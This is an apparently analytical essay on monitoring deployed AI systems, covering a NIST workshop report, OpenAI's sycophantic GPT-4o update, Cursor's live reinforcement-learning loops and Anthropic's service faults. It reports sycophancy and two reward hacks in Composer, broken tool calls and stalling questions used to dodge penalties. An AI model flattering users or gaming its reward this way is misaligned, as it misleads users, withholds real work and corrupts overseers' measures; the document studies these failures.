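Some problems affected every category. Participants complained of "a lack of standards" for monitoring and said it was often unclear what to measure. They also mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff, privacy, and how quickly vendors release new versions. Some warned of the "streetlight effect," in which people study whatever data are easiest to get. For example, a bank might watch its applicants' scores for a year because it has no data on defaults yet.

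Participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor systems, who should fix problems, and how often to check. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal monitoring "when there are many compliance failures." The same question applies to the EU's decision to let providers of credit models assess themselves.

### What a survey of opinion can establish

The report is good evidence that people in different kinds of organisation run into these problems, but it can't show how common or serious the problems are. NIST chose the participants in the smaller workshops and the papers that started the literature search. It also asked participants directly about gaps and barriers, so a long list of gaps was almost certain. More than half of the people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and only about a quarter worked for organisations that deploy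 or distribute AI. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and chat logs.

Comments on human factors made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. But they counted comments rather than people, so it could also mean that a few people talked about it a lot. Staff drafted the six categories with help from three language models before the largest workshop and revised them after participants had commented, so the categories aren't an independent discovery.

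Some methods do exist despite the reported lack of trusted ones. According to one of the reviewed papers, useful work may be going unnoticed because its authors describe it in other terms. For models that predict a clear outcome, such as default or sepsis, statisticians already have tests that stay valid however often someone looks at the results. These fields still lack agreement on which test to use, how large a loss to tolerate and what to do about small groups. The shortage of methods is probably more serious for generative AI, the report's main focus, because there is often no single correct answer to check against.

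The finding about responsibility is the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on how many people raised it. If experts who build, buy and evaluate these systems can't say whose job monitoring is, it is unsettled in practice. For high-risk systems, EU law will settle part of the question by making the provider responsible. But one participant went on to ask, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A hospital that notices a vendor's alarm is missing more cases can raise the alert rate or switch the alarm off, but usually only the vendor can repair the model. The vendor may not learn of the problem until the hospital sends it the results.

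## Language models retrained on their users' behaviour

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants see how users react within seconds or hours, while the vendor of a hospital alarm may never learn what happened to the patients. Some of these companies train the next version of their model on those reactions. This can make a model better liked without making it more accurate or useful. User approval is still a tempting measure because generative models, which US bank supervisors left out of their guidance, seldom have one correct answer to check against.

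### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

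The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting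 sycophancy.

A small change in the reward weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward, the frank answer earns the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.66. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its accounts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it's uncertain how much of the flattery came from that signal.

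### Why OpenAI released it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process did not test for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas this update could harm people using ChatGPT normally.

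OpenAI therefore had favourable numbers, but a few experts were uneasy. It gave more weight to the numbers, mainly because of the positive reaction in the A/B test, and later described this decision as "the wrong call."

OpenAI then promised to treat problems like deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most because it lets other evidence overrule user approval. The company also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but someone who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for months.

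### Approval as both target and evidence

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot whether their business plan is sound. Forty of the plans are sound and 60 have a serious flaw. One model gives frank answers and the other praises every plan. People with sound plans like both models equally, but people with flawed plans prefer praise:

| | Frank model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from people with sound plans | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
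| Thumbs-up from people with flawed plans | 24 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Total approval | 56% | 74% |
| Flawed plans the model warns about | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Training on approval would lead the model to praise users more, and an A/B test would then show an 18-point rise in approval. Because users are assigned at random, the test does show that the new version caused the rise. But this result doesn't answer the company's question, and recruiting more users would only make the company more certain of it. The health model that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs had a similar flaw.

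If a company trains a model on user approval, a rise in approval is good evidence that the training worked, but showing that quality rose requires a measure that isn't part of the reward. To test for sycophancy, a developer could show the model a set of plans, describing each one once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and count how often the verdict changes. Measuring a rate of 20% to within 4 percentage points takes about 385 pairs. The test needs no users and could run before release. It would have to stay out of training, or the model might learn to be consistent about plans and remain sycophantic about everything else.

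### Cursor's training loop

OpenAI's update was one of five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, has described releasing new versions of its models several times a day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and has just renamed it Grok Build. Almost everything known about Cursor's training loop comes from the company's own posts.

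Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

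0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximises its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

Training uses the policy gradient, a formula for how the average reward J changes with the model's parameters θ:

∇J(θ) = average of R(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s; θ)

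Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π is the probability that the model takes that action. The average must be over actions by the version being trained, so each time the parameters change, the company releases the new version to users to collect new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step for Tab.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Each cycle takes about five hours:

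1. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Software converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters.
3. The new version runs through a set of tests, including the in-house benchmark CursorBench.
4. If the tests find no significant regression, Cursor releases the version and the cycle starts again.

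The post doesn't define a significant regression or say what the company compares over longer periods, so small losses could accumulate from one version to the next.

CursorBench is a more independent check than user approval because it grades whether the code is correct. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that its tasks come from real sessions by the company's engineers, with the code they eventually committed as the reference solution. Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months. It also runs experiments on live traffic, which can catch a version whose output looks correct to an automated grader but "feels worse" to developers. Jain defends the benchmark partly by showing that its rankings match those live results better than public benchmarks do. This agreement is good evidence that the tasks resemble users' work, but it can't establish that the live results measure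 quality.

*Continually improving our agent harness*, a post by Heule and Katz about the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, describes two of the live measures. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed periods. The other is user satisfaction, which a language model infers from each user's reply. Moving on to the next feature counts as a sign of satisfaction, and pasting in an error report counts as a sign of dissatisfaction.

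### The reported gains

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they now accept about 30 of every 79. Hiding 21 suggestions that users would have rejected would raise the acceptance rate by 27% without improving the others. Jackson and colleagues wanted fewer distracting suggestions, so the change is a gain for users, but it isn't evidence that the model had become better at predicting what programmers want to write.

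In A/B tests for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The speed gain is the easiest to trust because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error for edit persistence or dissatisfied replies.

Sample size is probably not the main problem. If users originally kept 80% of edits and the gain is relative, a test would need about 7,300 edits for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, or somewhat more because edits by the same person tend to be alike. A busy coding tool could collect that many quickly, unlike a hospital with only 40 sepsis cases a year in a small patient group.

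Time is still a constraint, because at one version every five hours, Cursor would release more than 30 newer versions before it could know whether a given version's code had lasted a week. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, users may well complain about code that crashes, but probably not about a security flaw.

### Higher rewards without better work

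Reward hacking means that a model raises its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The company found two examples in Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, while a discarded call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

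In the second example, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often the model asked them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The company noticed and changed the reward.

This kind of hack can improve a headline measure. Suppose users make 700 easy requests and 300 risky ones, and keep 90% of easy edits and 50% of risky ones:

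| | Model attempts every request | Model asks a question about each risky one |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 1,000 | 700 |
| Edits users keep | 780 | 630 |
| Share of edits kept | 78% | 90% |

The share of edits kept rises by 12 points, although users get 150 fewer useful edits. In both of Composer's hacks, the model avoided a penalty by producing no outcome to score. A lender's default rate can look good in the same way, because rejected applicants can't default.

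Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users will notice because they have work to finish. Cursor did later find unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, so simulations aren't safe either. The argument is stronger for code than for conversation, because users are unlikely to approve of a program that doesn't run. But it holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want," and GPT-4o's users seem to have rewarded answers that were bad for them. Cursor also found the second hack by monitoring how often Composer made edits, which has to be tracked separately from whether users kept them.

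### Evidence from outside the companies

People outside OpenAI could see that the GPT-4o update caused harm, but not how often. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports users' complaints that the model had become obsequious, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful and delusional content. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of conversations with the old and new versions, graded by people who didn't know which was which. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives a rate. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) links to a randomised study of chatbots' psychosocial effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which suggests that measuring users' wellbeing directly was feasible.

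Outside tests of Cursor's models don't isolate the effect of live training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals leading models at a fraction of the price. But the company trains its coding models mainly in simulated environments, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extensive training on general coding ability before that. A high score could come from either of these stages or from live training. To measure the effect of live training, an outsider would need to test copies of one model from before and after a period of it, on tasks the company had never seen.

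Even Cursor has difficulty keeping test tasks out of its training data. It trained a later model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The company left that score out of the announcement. handyai's newsletter *Model Drop* reports that an outside test by Artificial Analysis found a hallucination rate of 54%, up from 25% for the previous Grok. Grok 4.5 differs from its predecessor in too many ways to attribute the increase to the user data, but the result shows why a company should track errors as well as approval.

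### Differences between groups of users

None of these accounts reports results for separate groups of users. OpenAI describes its A/B measures as aggregate, and Cursor's posts give only overall changes. An average could easily hide worse results for one group, such as people in a mental health crisis or programmers who use a rare language.

Breaking approval down by group wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. A person whose delusion the chatbot endorses may press thumbs-up. In coding, beginners may keep flawed code that an experienced programmer would delete. Suppose each group receives 1,000 edits, of which 100 are flawed, and keeps every edit that it doesn't recognise as flawed:

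| | Experienced programmers | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed edits removed | 80 | 20 |
| Share of edits kept | 92% | 98% |
| Flawed edits left in the code | 20 | 80 |

The tool leaves beginners with four times as many flaws, even though it seems to serve them better. Training on these reactions would also reward the model for half of the flawed edits. A fair comparison would need the same independent test of both groups' code.

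Groups may matter more in future because Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for specific organisations or kinds of work. Each version could suit its users better but would have fewer of them, so the company would lose some of its advantage in sample size.

### When the service fails and the model hasn't changed

A language model's answers can get worse for reasons other than training. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes requests going to the wrong servers, odd characters or broken code in the output, and a system that chose lower-quality responses too often. In NIST's categories, these were operational faults that damaged functionality, and they could have occurred without any change to the models' parameters.

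Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first reports were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's log, which dates one fault in Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4. By September 12, Anthropic had deployed fixes for all the causes it had identified, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

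OpenAI noticed its bad update in about three days, partly because the update reached everyone. The Sonnet 4 fault affected only a small percentage of requests, and a fault that rare can be hard to detect in an average. If a fault affects 1% of requests, and users complain about 25% of the affected answers instead of the usual 5%, the overall complaint rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%, which is probably less than it varies from day to day.

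Standard test questions may not reveal the fault either. If a company sends 1,000 through the live service and the model normally gets 90% right, about ten will reach the faulty servers. If accuracy on those ten falls to 70%, the company will see about two errors more than the 100 it expects, and chance could add or remove 19. Separating the results by server would work much better, since a few dozen rated answers from the faulty servers could reveal a complaint rate of 25%.

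Heule and Katz describe a similar approach to errors in Cursor's tools. The company calculates a normal error rate for each tool and model, and sends an alert when errors rise well above it. The alerts can catch failures that produce an error message, but a fluent wrong answer usually doesn't produce one.

Faults in the service are harder to identify when the model changes every five hours. If users become less satisfied, the cause could be the latest version, the servers, the surrounding software or a change in what people are asking for. The company could send the same requests to the latest version and to a frozen older one, both on the live servers. If only the latest version does worse than expected, the update is the likely cause. If both do worse than the frozen version did last week, the company should check the servers and software before retraining, so that the next version isn't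 trained on users' reactions to a server fault.
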